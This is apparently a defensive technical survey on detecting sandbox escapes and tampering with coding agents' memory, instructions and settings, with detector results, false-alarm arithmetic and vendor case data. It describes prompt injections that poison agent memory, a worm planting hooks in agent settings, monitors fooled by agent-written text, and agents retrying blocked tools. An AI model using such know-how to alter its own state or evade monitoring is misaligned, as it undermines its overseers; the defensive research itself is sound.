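TraceAegis (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns normal behaviour from an agent's tool calls instead of its system calls. The paper's example agent directs patients to hospital departments. TraceAegis learns which tools the agent calls before others in normal sessions, and splits each session into short units. A language model then summarises the conditions for each unit, for example that patients with knee or arm pain go to orthopaedics.

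TraceAegis first checks the order of the agent's actions in a new session. For example, the order is wrong if the agent contacts a department before looking up the symptoms. If the order is normal, TraceAegis then checks the conditions, so it can also flag an agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

Liu and colleagues built one dataset for this agent and another for an agent that handles purchase requests. Each dataset had 1,300 harmless traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces had an unfamiliar order, and the other half had a familiar order but the wrong content. The table shows the best result among five language models for each agent. F1 combines the true-positive rate and precision into one score with a maximum of 1.

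| Agent | Language model | True-positive rate | Precision | F1 with TraceAegis | F1 of the model alone |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hospital | DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | 96.7% | 0.965 | 0.850 |
| Purchasing | GPT-OSS-120B | 93.3% | 94.0% | 0.936 | 0.648 |

The results depended heavily on the language model. With Gemma 3 27B, the weakest of the five, F1 fell to 0.814 for the hospital agent and 0.739 for the purchasing agent. The published figures imply that the test used 300 abnormal and 300 harmless traces for each agent. If so, TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 10 harmless hospital traces (3 percent) and 18 harmless purchasing traces (6 percent). Its precision would therefore be lower at a company where nearly every session is harmless.

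In a separate exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 deliberately altered sequences, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many normal sequences it flagged.

All of these agents follow a fairly fixed workflow. A coding agent, by contrast, may do most of its work through a single shell tool, so its sequence of tool calls could be "shell, shell, shell" in both a normal session and an attack. TraceAegis therefore seems better suited to business agents with many specific tools than to coding agents.

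### Why an agent's normal behaviour is hard to learn

Most programs do what their code allows, so a defender can run one for a while and build a profile of its normal behaviour. Hernández and Lo Prete point out that a coding agent's behaviour depends on its prompt, which changes with every request. If a developer asks the agent to explain a module, it only reads files. If the developer then asks it to replace a library, the same agent downloads packages, compiles code and starts a database for the tests. A profile built from the first task would flag most of the second, while a profile broad enough for any request would miss many attacks.

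In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmless and malicious agent behaviour overlap. They recorded 4,047 agent sessions, some harmless and some with one of 17 kinds of attack. On the system-call measurements most useful for detection, the median harmless session matched the median malicious one. The two groups differed only in about the top tenth of values. A detector that looks for sessions far from the average would therefore miss many attacks.

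King and colleagues also compared detectors that used system calls, detectors that used the prompt, tool descriptions and transcript, and detectors that used both. Those that used both generally worked best, because each source revealed some attacks that the other did not. This supports the idea behind AgentSight, although they did not test that tool.

A defender can make normal behaviour easier to learn by limiting an agent to one type of task, one repository and one set of tools. An agent that only updates libraries in a single project each night should contact the same package servers, change the same few files and run the same tests. A company that uses agents for several such jobs should keep a separate profile of normal behaviour for each. The benefit may be limited, since *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) found that workload-specific profiles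 only modestly improved the detection of harmful changes to an agent's own files.

Defenders can also write down what a session should do. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes comparing events with these stated expectations and using rule-based, anomaly and graph detectors as supporting evidence. This suits varied work, because a defender may know that a session needs no network access even if they can't predict which files it will open.

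No learned profile is proof against deliberate evasion, because an attacker can shape activity to look normal.

### Exceptions that don't disable the rule

Suppose the credential rule has no exceptions yet and raises 30 alerts on its first day, all from ordinary pushes. The quickest way to stop them is to add an exception for all processes descended from the agent, but this would prevent the rule from ever firing again, because it applies only to those processes.

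A safer exception specifies the program's signer, path, arguments and destination. The table shows the effect of each added condition in the ssh example.

| Exception | What it still hides |
|---|---|
| Any child of the agent | Everything the rule could flag |
| Any program named ssh | A different program with the same name |
| The genuine ssh, by signer and path | Use of any key to reach any server |
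| The genuine ssh, with the key and arguments of an approved push | A push to another server, if a settings file redirects the server's name |
| The same, with a connection to the company's code server | A harmful push to the approved server |

On Linux, the defender can check the program's hash instead of its signer. An exception for Python or Node.js also needs the script's hash.

The destination is harder to check because the connection and the file read are separate events. A detector that only sends alerts can wait a few seconds and combine the two events. One that blocks the read must act immediately, so it needs a separate network rule to restrict the destination.

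Each exception should also have an owner and an expiry date, so that someone has to confirm that the agent still needs it.

### From recording to blocking

A defender can tune a detector from any of the four families in this order:

1. **Record without alerting.** Run each session in its own container if possible, so that its events are easy to separate. When King and colleagues checked this arrangement with 30 sessions, none of the 8,240 events appeared in the wrong session's log. Keep recording until new patterns become rare. In the printing study, that happened after about 1,000 jobs, but a varied coding agent will probably need much longer.
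2. **Label the sessions.** Decide in advance what counts as an incident. King and colleagues counted a session as malicious only if the attack took effect. When they also counted sessions in which the attack did not take effect, including those where the agent never used the malicious material, detector scores fell by 0.08 to 0.18 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Look for real incidents in the recordings too, because a detector that trains on one will treat it as normal.
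3. **Write narrow exceptions.** Start with the harmless events that cause the most alerts, and record the reason for each exception.
4. **Test on held-out sessions.** Use sessions that played no part in training or in writing the exceptions, preferably from later dates and other repositories. If the detector raises no false alarms in 300 harmless sessions, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1 percent.
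5. **Replay known escapes.** Feed the detector the recorded events from past incidents and authorized tests. Nothing runs during a replay, so this is safe. If an exception hides an incident that the rule should catch, make the exception narrower. For a detector that learns from examples of attacks, keep at least one whole type of attack out of its training, so that the test includes something unfamiliar.
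6. **Turn on alerts.** Have people review them for several weeks and record which ones were real. Go back to step 3 if the same harmless cause keeps appearing.
7. **Block.** Begin with rules that have been very precise in practice and can make their decision before the operation takes place. A false alarm now interrupts someone's work, so developers need a quick way to report one.

Running several detectors together reduces misses but adds false alarms. Hofmeyr and colleagues give the arithmetic for detectors whose errors are independent. If four detectors each miss 30 percent of attacks, only 0.8 percent of attacks (0.3⁴) get past all four. If each also flags 5 percent of harmless sessions, together they average one false alarm for every five harmless sessions. Detectors that share a sensor are not independent, so the real reduction in misses will usually be smaller.

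The defender should repeat the tests after each release of the agent, because a new version may start a different shell, move its executable or add an option that turns off the sandbox. Forrest and colleagues noted that a sequence database is specific to a program's version and configuration, and UNICORN needs retraining for similar reasons.

Before developers receive a new version of the agent, the defender should run it on a few ordinary tasks and a harmless test that ought to raise an alert, such as reading a decoy credential, as well as replaying old recordings. The recordings contain the old version's paths and process names, so if the new version uses a different path, a rule can pass every replay and still fail to recognise the agent.

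## Tests of detectors on changes to an agent's settings, instructions and memory

An agent loads its settings, instructions and memory at the start of each session, so an attacker who can change them can alter its behavior without modifying the program. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) rates both tampering with configuration files and overwriting the agent's source code as particularly critical, because either could lead to a takeover of the whole machine.

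A defender can compare a changed binary with the vendor's release, but has no such reference for an agent's settings, instructions and memory. For example, nobody publishes the correct contents of a user's memory file, and the agent may have good reasons to change it.

### What a changed file can do

Settings can start programs outside the sandbox, for example through hooks. A worm called Mini Shai-Hulud exploited this in May 2026. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it compromised about 323 npm packages and added a start-up hook to Claude Code's settings and a task to VS Code's. Its credential-stealing program then ran whenever the developer opened a session or a project. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) reports that the worm left the developer's own hooks in place, so nothing would have appeared broken.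 A check of the agent binary would also have missed the change.

Changes to instructions and memory act more indirectly, by influencing what the model decides to do. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, using OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its owner's machine. They connected it to a real email account and to a payment service in test mode, then tried 12 harmful scenarios with four models. With its self-state unchanged, the agent carried out the harmful action in 24.6 percent of cases on average. After the researchers altered one type of self-state, the rate rose to between 64 and 74 percent, depending on the type. In one case, the agent had asked for confirmation before refunding a batch of charges, but it issued the refunds without asking once it had a false memory that the owner regularly did so.

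*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that the agent follows such entries because it has no way to tell an instruction the user wrote from one that someone else inserted.

The same files change in ordinary use. OpenClaw's agent, for example, updates its own memory and instruction files as it learns. According to Cisco, Anthropic says it intentionally allows scripts running as the user to modify settings and memories. After Cisco's researchers showed that an altered memory could steer Claude Code, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. This gives the memories less authority over the model but doesn't stop a script from changing them.

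### How Chen and colleagues set up their test

Chen and colleagues tested how well ordinary operating-system tools handle what they call self-state attacks, in which an attacker gets an agent to use its legitimate permissions to change its own memory, instructions or configuration. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent's decisions, for example through instructions hidden in a web page, and that the kernel and monitoring tools were intact.

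They used one lightweight agent, modelled on OpenClaw, with four workloads: coding, knowledge work, computer operations and general assistance. There were three sets of runs:

- **Training:** 176 normal runs from 81 scenarios.
- **Normal test runs:** 60 runs, from 20 other scenarios repeated three times each. The agent changed its self-state in 32 of these runs and left it alone in 28.
- **Attacks:** 55 runs. In 35, malicious content in a message, a file or a tool's output led the model to make a lasting change. In the other 20, the researchers made the change directly under the agent's account, for example by deleting a file or making it unreadable.

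Five sources recorded each run: the Linux file-notification services inotify and fanotify, the audit system, eBPF, and a Sysdig system-call capture. The normal runs had no recorded event losses. In a separate check, the sources picked up all 16 combinations of four file operations and four kinds of self-state file. Poor results are therefore more likely to come from the detectors than from gaps in the recording.

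None of the attacks altered the agent binary, so the results don't measure how well detectors catch a modified program. Each attack was also a single event in one session. An attacker who spread a change over many small edits might be harder to detect.

### What the detectors flagged

AIDE, a file-integrity checker, compared hashes and other file properties before and after each run. Falco had a rule for any change the agent made to self-state. STIDE looked for unfamiliar sequences of system calls, and UNICORN looked for unusual provenance graphs. The other five detectors used the size and timing of writes. Three of them, logistic regression, CART and FIGS, were also trained on labelled examples of attacks. Logistic regression adds up weighted measurements, CART builds one decision tree, and FIGS adds together several small trees.

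| Detector | Attacks flagged | Normal runs flagged | Normal runs flagged, self-state changed | Normal runs flagged, self-state unchanged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIDE | 52 of 55 (95%) | 32 of 60 (53%) | 32 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
| Falco | 43 of 55 (78%) | 21 of 60 (35%) | 21 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
| STIDE | 55 of 55 (100%) | 58 of 60 (97%) | 32 of 32 | 26 of 28 |
| UNICORN | 35 of 41 (85%) | 35 of 47 (74%) | 27 of 27 | 8 of 20 |
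| Size and timing, one baseline | 19 of 23 (83%) | 10 of 60 (17%) | 10 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
| Size and timing, baseline per workload | 20 of 23 (87%) | 7 of 60 (12%) | 7 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
| Logistic regression | 15 of 23 (65%) | 7 of 60 (12%) | 7 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
| CART | 15 of 23 (65%) | 3 of 60 (5%) | 3 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
| FIGS | 13 of 23 (57%) | 3 of 60 (5%) | 3 of 32 | 0 of 28 |

AIDE flagged 95 percent of the attacks, but it also flagged every normal run that changed self-state. It detects that a file has changed, but its alerts don't indicate whether the change was malicious.

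AIDE's false-positive rate therefore depends mostly on how often the agent changes its own files. Across the training and test runs, the agent did so in only 9 of 60 coding sessions, compared with about 50 of 60 knowledge-work sessions. If AIDE monitored only a coding agent, it might raise a false alarm in about 15 percent of sessions instead of 53 percent. That rate could be tolerable if someone is willing to look at each change.

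STIDE caught every attack, but it did worse because it also flagged 26 of the 28 normal runs in which the agent left its self-state alone. In this test, a single unfamiliar sequence of six calls in one of the agent's core processes was enough to trigger an alert. A less sensitive threshold might have helped, but the researchers didn't test one.

UNICORN could not process 14 of the attack runs and 13 of the normal runs, which the table excludes. Chen and colleagues were right not to count these runs as "no alert", because doing so would have lowered the false-positive rate to 58 percent without improving the detector.

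The five write-based detectors raised fewer false alarms, but they work only on writes to known files with a usable size measurement. Only 23 of the 55 attacks included such a write. CART alone would have caught 15 of the 55 attacks (27 percent), and another detector would have been needed for deletions and permission changes.

All these rates are uncertain because the 60 normal runs came from 20 scenarios, and repeats of a scenario tend to produce the same result. The 95 percent interval for the false-positive rate is 33 to 73 percent for AIDE and 0 to 13 percent for CART. CART's three false alarms could all have come from a single scenario. The four workloads were chosen to differ from one another, so their average doesn't represent agents in general.

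### How the size-and-timing score works

The two unsupervised write-based detectors learn what is normal for each combination of file and operation, such as writes to the memory file. They then score each new write:

score = max(|*s* − mean size change| / *σₛ*, |*t* − mean log interval| / *σₜ*)

Here *s* is the change in the file's size, and *t* is the logarithm of the time since the last write of the same kind. The two *σ* values are standard deviations that measure how much normal writes varied in the training runs. The detector flags the run if any write scores 2 or more.

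Suppose normal writes to the memory file add 200 bytes on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and the agent now adds 320 bytes. The size part of the score is |320 − 200| / 50 = 2.4. If the timing part is 0.9, the score is the larger of the two, 2.4, and the detector raises an alert. An addition of 230 bytes with the same timing would score 0.9 and raise no alert, regardless of its content.

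The size deviation can't fall below one byte or 10 percent of the mean change, so a slightly longer write doesn't cause a false alarm in a file whose changes are usually almost the same size. But a combination of file and operation that never occurred in training gets an effectively infinite score, so the detector may flag an agent's first legitimate update to a particular settings file.

Chen and colleagues thought a separate baseline for each workload might help, since an operations agent changes its settings more often than a coding agent does. With separate baselines, false alarms fell from 10 to 7 of the 60 normal runs, and the detector caught one more of the 23 attacks. This gain is modest and could be due to chance, since the intervals for the two false-positive rates, 5 to 32 percent and 0 to 27 percent, largely overlap. Dividing the training data also leaves each baseline with only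 35 to 51 runs.

### When two writes look identical

A more basic reason these detectors struggle is that a harmful change can come from the same account, affect the same file and add the same number of bytes as a harmless one. Suppose an agent that handles invoices adds a line to its memory file saying that a customer prefers PDF. The next day, a hidden instruction in an email leads it to add a line of the same length to that file, telling it to send copies of all invoices to an outside address.

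The detector here receives only the account, file, type of operation, size and timing. If these are identical for a malicious write and a legitimate one, the detector has to flag both or neither, and more training data or a better algorithm wouldn't help. Canale and Soulis's "behavioural twins" argument applies the same reasoning to whole programs.

The argument is valid but limited. It requires only that some malicious writes match legitimate ones, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that all do. In their test, the detector with a separate baseline for each workload flagged 20 of 23 attacks but only 7 of the 32 normal runs that changed self-state, so many malicious writes evidently differed from legitimate ones in size or timing. But the researchers took their attacks from a prepared catalogue and did not tune them against each detector. An attacker can often express the same instruction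 in more or fewer words, so the detector may perform worse against someone who tries to match the agent's usual writes.

The argument also applies only to a detector that receives nothing beyond those inputs. A detector that receives the text of the change, its source or the user's request may be able to distinguish the two invoice notes. A hash of the file doesn't help because, although it differs between the two writes, nobody knows in advance which hash is the good one.

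A record of which process changed which file may not be enough to detect an attack. Chen and colleagues compared 21 attacks with 21 matching normal runs. In all 42, the telemetry identified the changed file and traced the process that wrote to it back to the agent. Where the relevant content had come from a file, they could follow the chain from that file to the write in 12 of 13 attacks and all 13 matching normal runs. This would be very useful to an investigator, but a detector can't use the existence of the chain to recognise an attack, because normal runs produce it too.

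### Which extra information helps

The source of the text seems to be one of the most useful pieces of information to add to a detector's input. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested a language-model classifier that checks each list of new memories before the agent stores it. The classifier separated malicious lists from harmless ones perfectly on the test data, but it also flagged legitimate instructions from the user. Asking it where an instruction had come from largely removed those false alarms. This supports the idea that context can help distinguish malicious text from similar legitimate text, although a perfect score on one team's own test data is not strong evidence about new attacks. *Pincer* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks have bypassed defences that look for suspicious passages in an agent's context and memory.

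Access to the text of a proposed change is not enough on its own. Wang and colleagues instructed OpenClaw's agent to be cautious about changing its memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval. The model could read every proposed change in full. The table shows how often it changed the file anyway.

| Model | Malicious changes, before | Malicious changes, after | Legitimate changes, before | Legitimate changes, after |
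|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% | 16.8% | 100% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 10.0% |

On average, the acceptance rate for malicious changes fell from 87 to 5 percent, but the rate for legitimate ones also fell, by about 93 percent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent accepted malicious changes slightly more often than legitimate ones. The comparison is a little harsh because the researchers checked only whether the file had changed. A legitimate update awaiting the owner's approval would have counted as blocked, though the owner might have approved it soon after. Even so, the instruction made the models refuse nearly all changes and did very little to help them tell malicious ones from legitimate ones.

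The extra information also has to come from a source the agent can't edit. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports experiments on three deployed command-line agents in which a monitoring model evaluated text that the agent controlled and a resumed session accepted a forged record as genuine. If a detector relies on the agent's explanation of why it is saving a memory, a compromised agent can supply a convincing one. The user's original request, stored under another account before the agent starts work, would be much better evidence.

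### Barriers and a separate update step

If detection is this difficult, a defender might prefer to stop the agent from changing the files. Chen and colleagues tested five ways of protecting a memory file against six kinds of change, including adding text, replacing the file and deleting it.

| Protection | Changes blocked, of 6 |
|---|---:|
| Read-only file owned by the agent's account | 3 |
| Read-only file owned by the administrator | 4 |
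| Immutable flag on the file | 6 |
| AppArmor | 6 |
| Landlock | 6 |

Marking a file read-only protects its contents, but an account that can write to the surrounding folder can still replace or delete the file. The last three protections stopped every change. They also stopped an approved update by the same account, because the kernel had no way to check for approval. The test covered one file and six operations, so it doesn't prove that any of the three would stop every possible change.

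Blocking all changes by the agent works well for files it has no need to change. NVIDIA's team advises that only the user should edit configuration files, by hand, and that the development tool should not give the user the option of approving an agent's edit. Tenable recommends storing the expected hashes of settings files and stopping an automated build if a file's hash doesn't match. The list of protected files also has to be long enough. Canale and Soulis point out that many agents read tool-server settings from the project folder as well as from the user's profile, and their own detector's catalogue covers only the profile.

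Claude Code's sandbox stops shell commands from editing the settings files, but the harness can still save a choice that the user makes at a prompt. Anthropic explains that a command could otherwise grant itself permissions. A defender can therefore distinguish a sandboxed command's attempt to write to a settings file, which is an attempt to cross a boundary, from a legitimate update. But the harness also runs the model's built-in editing tool, so a defender needs the log of tool calls to tell the model's edits from the user's choices.

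Memory is harder to protect this way because the agent has to update it. *Pincer* observes that forbidding memory prevents this kind of poisoning but also prevents the agent from learning from past work. Chen and colleagues suggest making each update a separate security decision, for example through a trusted program called an update broker. They don't give a detailed design, but one could work like this:

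1. The agent's account can read self-state but can't write to it.
2. To save a memory, the agent sends the proposed text to the broker, which runs under another account.
3. The broker checks what kind of file the change affects, what the user asked for and where the text came from.
4. It accepts the change, rejects it or asks a person.
5. If it accepts, it writes the change and logs the reason.

In the invoice example, the broker could accept the customer's preference but hold back the outside address because it came from an email. Any attempt by the agent to write directly to the file would be a clear anomaly. The broker would still face a difficult decision, but it would have more information than a file monitor.

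Chen and colleagues did not build or test a broker, but related systems suggest how one might behave. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) describes a gate for shared agent memory that can accept, reject, quarantine or rewrite a new entry. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) measures the drawbacks of GovMem, a gate meant to stop agents from storing unreliable lessons. On 120 real examples, GovMem reduced the rate of wrongly stored memories from 37 to 3 percent. But it directly accepted fewer than half of the memories worth keeping, and its review burden was 69 percent. People examined another 133 candidate memories from coding agents and judged none safe to store automatically. GovMem deals mainly with mistakes rather than attacks, but a broker could easily have the same problem and send the user so much to review that the user stops reading it.

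The broker also depends on correct information about where a text came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, identifies this as an open weakness of designs that tie each write to its source. It adds that no benchmark yet measures the storage and delay these designs add. *ClawMMU* (2026) proposes a similar protection layer but has not yet measured how often the owner must approve an action.

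### Backups that the agent cannot reach

Some malicious changes will get through, so a defender needs a way to undo them. Chen and colleagues stored backups under either the agent's own account or a protected one, then corrupted the agent's self-state. Both kinds of backup restored it when the attack didn't target the backups, but only the protected ones survived when the attack also tried to destroy them. In a further test, protected backups restored the exact original files after all eight attacks.

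Choosing which backup to restore is harder. Suppose a system makes a backup every night, an attacker changes the agent's memory on Monday afternoon, and the user notices on Thursday. Wednesday night's backup contains the attacker's change, but restoring Sunday night's clean backup discards everything useful the agent has learned since. The loss depends on the workload. The agent changed an average of 0.15 self-state files or groups of files per coding session and 2.09 per operations session. Chen and colleagues always knew which backup was good, so they didn't test this choice.

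*SafeHarness* (2026) describes a system that includes memory in its regular checkpoints and restores the latest one when it confirms an attack. This should work if detection is quick, but if the attack began before the latest checkpoint, the system would bring back the corrupted memory.

A defender could instead remove only the malicious line, but the agent may already have saved other records based on it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested a filter that keeps withdrawn memories away from the agent. The filter prevented every unsafe action as long as the agent stored nothing new. Once the agent had saved its own conclusions from a bad memory, some unsafe actions returned, because those new records had not been withdrawn and the filter let them through. An investigator should therefore use the process and file records to list everything the agent wrote after the first malicious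 change.

Clean-up also has to extend beyond memory. For an attack like Mini Shai-Hulud, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* advises inspecting and rebuilding start-up settings, project hooks, editor tasks, skills, plugins and any configuration synchronised between machines. A copy left in one of these places could restore the malicious settings the next time the developer opens the project.

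## What false alarms cost

When a detector flags a harmless session, the false alarm takes up an analyst's time or interrupts the agent's work. The number of false alarms per true alarm depends on the detector's error rates and how rare escapes are.

### Precision when escapes are rare

Let *p* be the base rate, the share of all sessions that contain an escape. If TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR is the false-positive rate, then:

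precision = (TPR × *p*) / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*))

The numerator is the share of all sessions that contain an escape and raise an alert. The last term is the share that are harmless but still raise one. When *p* is tiny, 1 − *p* is almost 1, so false alarms far outnumber real ones unless the false-positive rate is also tiny.

People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge this kind of evidence, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the fallacy to computer security. It starts with a medical test that is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

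He then imagines a small computer site that produces 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of 66 percent, and a detector that caught 70 percent would have a precision of 58 percent. With one false alarm per 1,000 events, a detector would raise 100 false alarms a day, and its precision would be about 2 percent at best.

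The same calculation works for agents. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and one session in 100,000 contains an escape. Its detector catches 95 percent of escapes and flags 1 percent of harmless sessions. An escape then happens about once every ten days, while the detector raises about 100 false alerts every day. Only about one alert in 1,050 is real, a precision of 0.095 percent.

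| False-positive rate | False alerts | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 100 a day | 0.095% |
| 0.1% | 10 a day | 0.94% |
| 0.01% | 1 a day | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | 1 every ten days | 49% |

Precision is 50 percent when real and false alerts are equally common. This requires a false-positive rate of TPR × *p* / (1 − *p*), which is 0.00095 percent, or about one false alarm in 105,000 harmless sessions. Catching more escapes would barely raise precision. A detector that caught all of them but still flagged 1 percent of harmless sessions would have a precision of only 0.1 percent.

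To be 95 percent confident of such a low rate, the company would also need about 316,000 harmless sessions in a row without a false alarm, which would take just over a month. Published detectors have far higher false alarm rates. In the tests on self-state, Chen and colleagues' detectors flagged between 3 and 58 of 60 normal runs, and even the lowest of those rates would mean 500 false alerts a day at this company.

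A false-positive rate is also hard to interpret without its unit. King and colleagues' test sessions averaged about 275 events. If a detector wrongly flags one event in 100,000 and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 0.27 percent of sessions of that length, which would be 27 false alerts a day for the company in the example. Accuracy, the share of all sessions that a detector classifies correctly, is even less informative, because a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.999 percent accurate in this example.

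Requiring a second piece of evidence can raise precision. Suppose a second check examines only the flagged sessions, flags 90 percent of the real escapes and 1 percent of the harmless sessions, and makes its errors independently of the first. False alerts fall from 100 a day to one, and precision rises to about 8 percent, but the two checks together catch 85.5 percent of escapes instead of 95 percent. The actual improvement will often be smaller, because an unusual but harmless build may well trigger both checks.

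### What companies have found in practice

No one appears to have published a false-positive rate for sandbox-escape alerts in everyday use of coding agents. Several organizations have published related figures, but each measures something different.

The largest set of alerts comes from ordinary network security. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts recorded at a US supercomputing centre from 2018 to 2022. Only 0.01 percent were connected to a successful attack. At least 27 percent came from failed attacks, and another 49 percent were benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matched an event with a legitimate explanation. The network monitor still missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in that period.

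The centre's network is unusually open to outsiders, and the data contain no alerts from software on individual machines, so the percentages won't apply to agents. But benign triggers are likely to be a large part of the problem with agents too. A rule may correctly report that an agent read a stored password when the user wanted the agent to read it, and fixing errors in the rule won't remove that alert.

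In *When AI agents look like attackers*, the security company Sophos examined seven days of data from its Windows customers in June 2026 and counted the machines on which its software had blocked something an AI agent started. Attempts to access credentials made up 56.2 percent of these blocks, and suspicious ways of running code made up 28.8 percent.

The most common credential rule fires when a process decrypts passwords or other private data saved by a browser. One cause of these alerts was a popular add-on that lets coding agents control a browser. Sophos considers this activity almost certainly harmless but still thinks the rule should have fired, since a thief would do the same thing. Another rule, more than five years old, looked for a way of formatting commands that attackers used as a disguise. Agents now write commands in a similar style, so Sophos narrowed that rule.

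In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official website, and Sophos blocked the Windows tool it used. Codex tried that tool several more times, then switched to a different one, which Sophos also blocked. This kind of switch is now much weaker evidence that a human attacker is at the keyboard, which is how defenders have traditionally interpreted it.

The Sophos percentages are shares of alerts, not false-positive rates. Sophos doesn't say how many machines ran agents without causing a block, or how many of the blocks were mistakes. For example, it couldn't determine the purpose of a start-up script that the coding agent Cursor tried to install. Sophos describes the data as a first pass.

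The data company Snowflake went further and reviewed the sessions its detector had flagged. The detector looks for people who misuse an agent for cyberattacks or other unauthorized work, so it isn't a sandbox-escape detector. The review covered 610 flagged sessions from inside the company:

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
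| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorized work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was therefore between 3.4 and 8 percent, depending on how many of the 28 undecided sessions were real incidents. Most of the authorized sessions involved work that resembles an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks. Snowflake found that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for knowing what the user had asked for and was allowed to do. The company says the figures don't represent accuracy in production. The figures also exclude any incidents the detector missed, because the reviewers looked only at flagged sessions.

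OpenAI's internal monitor for coding agents seems to produce far fewer alerts. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it checked tens of millions of coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. It raised none at the highest level. If there were at least 10 million sessions, the monitor flagged at most about 0.01 percent of them, and its false-positive rate was no higher than that. The figure isn't directly comparable because this monitor looks for agents that act against the user's intentions. It does suggest that a company can keep alerts few enough for people to review, although a low alert rate alone doesn't show that a monitor catches much.

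### One chain of events with two explanations

Some alerts remain ambiguous even after a careful investigation. The security company Elastic describes a case from 23 July 2026 on a developer's Mac, where Claude Code was running with an option that reduces permission prompts. Elastic's software recorded three things that the session's processes did:

- They repeatedly contacted a login page at a temporary public address until it responded, then logged in with a password that was visible in the command. They went on to download business figures, including one labelled "spend".
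- They opened a tunnel that made a service on the laptop reachable from the internet.
- They installed start-up entries to keep the tunnel running and check regularly that it worked.

This could be an intrusion. Malware often contacts its operator repeatedly until it gets a reply, and attackers use the same free tunnel services to hide. The start-up entries would preserve an attacker's access after a restart. The commands also contained a Russian word, which could look like a clue to the attacker's identity.

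The activity could also have come from a developer who asked the agent to put a private advertising dashboard online and make sure the login worked. The Russian word means "check", and the tunnel services are popular with developers. Elastic concluded that the evidence supported both explanations.

Elastic recommends recording both explanations in such cases and keeping the serious alerts active, even when the parent process is a trusted coding agent. This makes sense because the harmless explanation still leaves an administrative page that strangers can reach, which is a risk. But Elastic also has a rule that fires whenever an AI tool starts another program, including a routine `git status`. It uses these alerts only to show which agent was involved and when, until something more serious appears, such as a stolen secret, a tunnel or a new start-up entry.

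The developer's original request or a short conversation with the developer might have settled the case. More process data might not have, since both explanations predict the same processes.

### Who pays for a false alarm

False alarms most obviously take up analysts' time. If each of the 100 daily alerts in the example takes ten minutes, the company needs almost 17 hours of work a day, or about two full-time analysts, who will see a real escape about once every ten days. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, found that some kinds of rules add significantly to this work, including very general rules, rules that don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, and rules that don't limit repeated alerts. The last two matter especially for agents, which often retry a failed command. A single alert could have listed all of Codex's attempts to download the Python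 installer.

Analysts may also stop taking the alerts seriously. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the later journal version of his paper, Axelsson cites research on people who monitor power stations, factories and ships, and concludes that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. No experiments had tested this for computer security at the time, but his conclusion suggests that 50 percent precision may not be enough to keep analysts' trust.

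False alarms can keep developers from using their tools. In *False Positive*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the security program SentinelOne quarantined Google's coding tool Antigravity as ransomware. The user suspects that the tool's rapid file changes triggered the alarm. Administrators refused to make an exception until the file had a better reputation worldwide, so the user could not run the tool. This is one person's account, and neither Google nor SentinelOne had confirmed it in the post.

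Killing a session can do more harm than blocking a tool. The agent may be hours into a task, and the developer loses any work it hasn't saved. If the agent was halfway through changing a database, stopping it could leave the database in a state that takes longer to repair than the task took to run.

False alarms can also lead people to turn off their protection. *[PSA] Malwarebytes is quarantining the Antigravity extension this morning*, another user's post, describes antivirus software that disabled the same tool without showing a notification. The user advises others to restore the files and exclude the tool's whole folder from scanning. That gets the tool working again, but the antivirus program would also miss any malicious file added to the folder later. If the agent can write to that folder, the program would also miss changes the agent makes to its own code there.

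Security teams can make a similar mistake when they suppress alerts. In *FP*, a post on the security company Rapid7's forum, a user describes a high-priority rule that fired whenever Claude Code checked which Python versions were installed. The user's team added an exception for any command containing text found in Claude Code's temporary file names. They considered also checking the parent program's location but decided it wasn't necessary, so the exception hides every matching command that contains the text, whichever program started it. The user calls the exception "zero-risk" in the team's environment so far, but it suppresses the alerts that could prove this wrong. A narrower exception, like the earlier one for ssh, would be safer.

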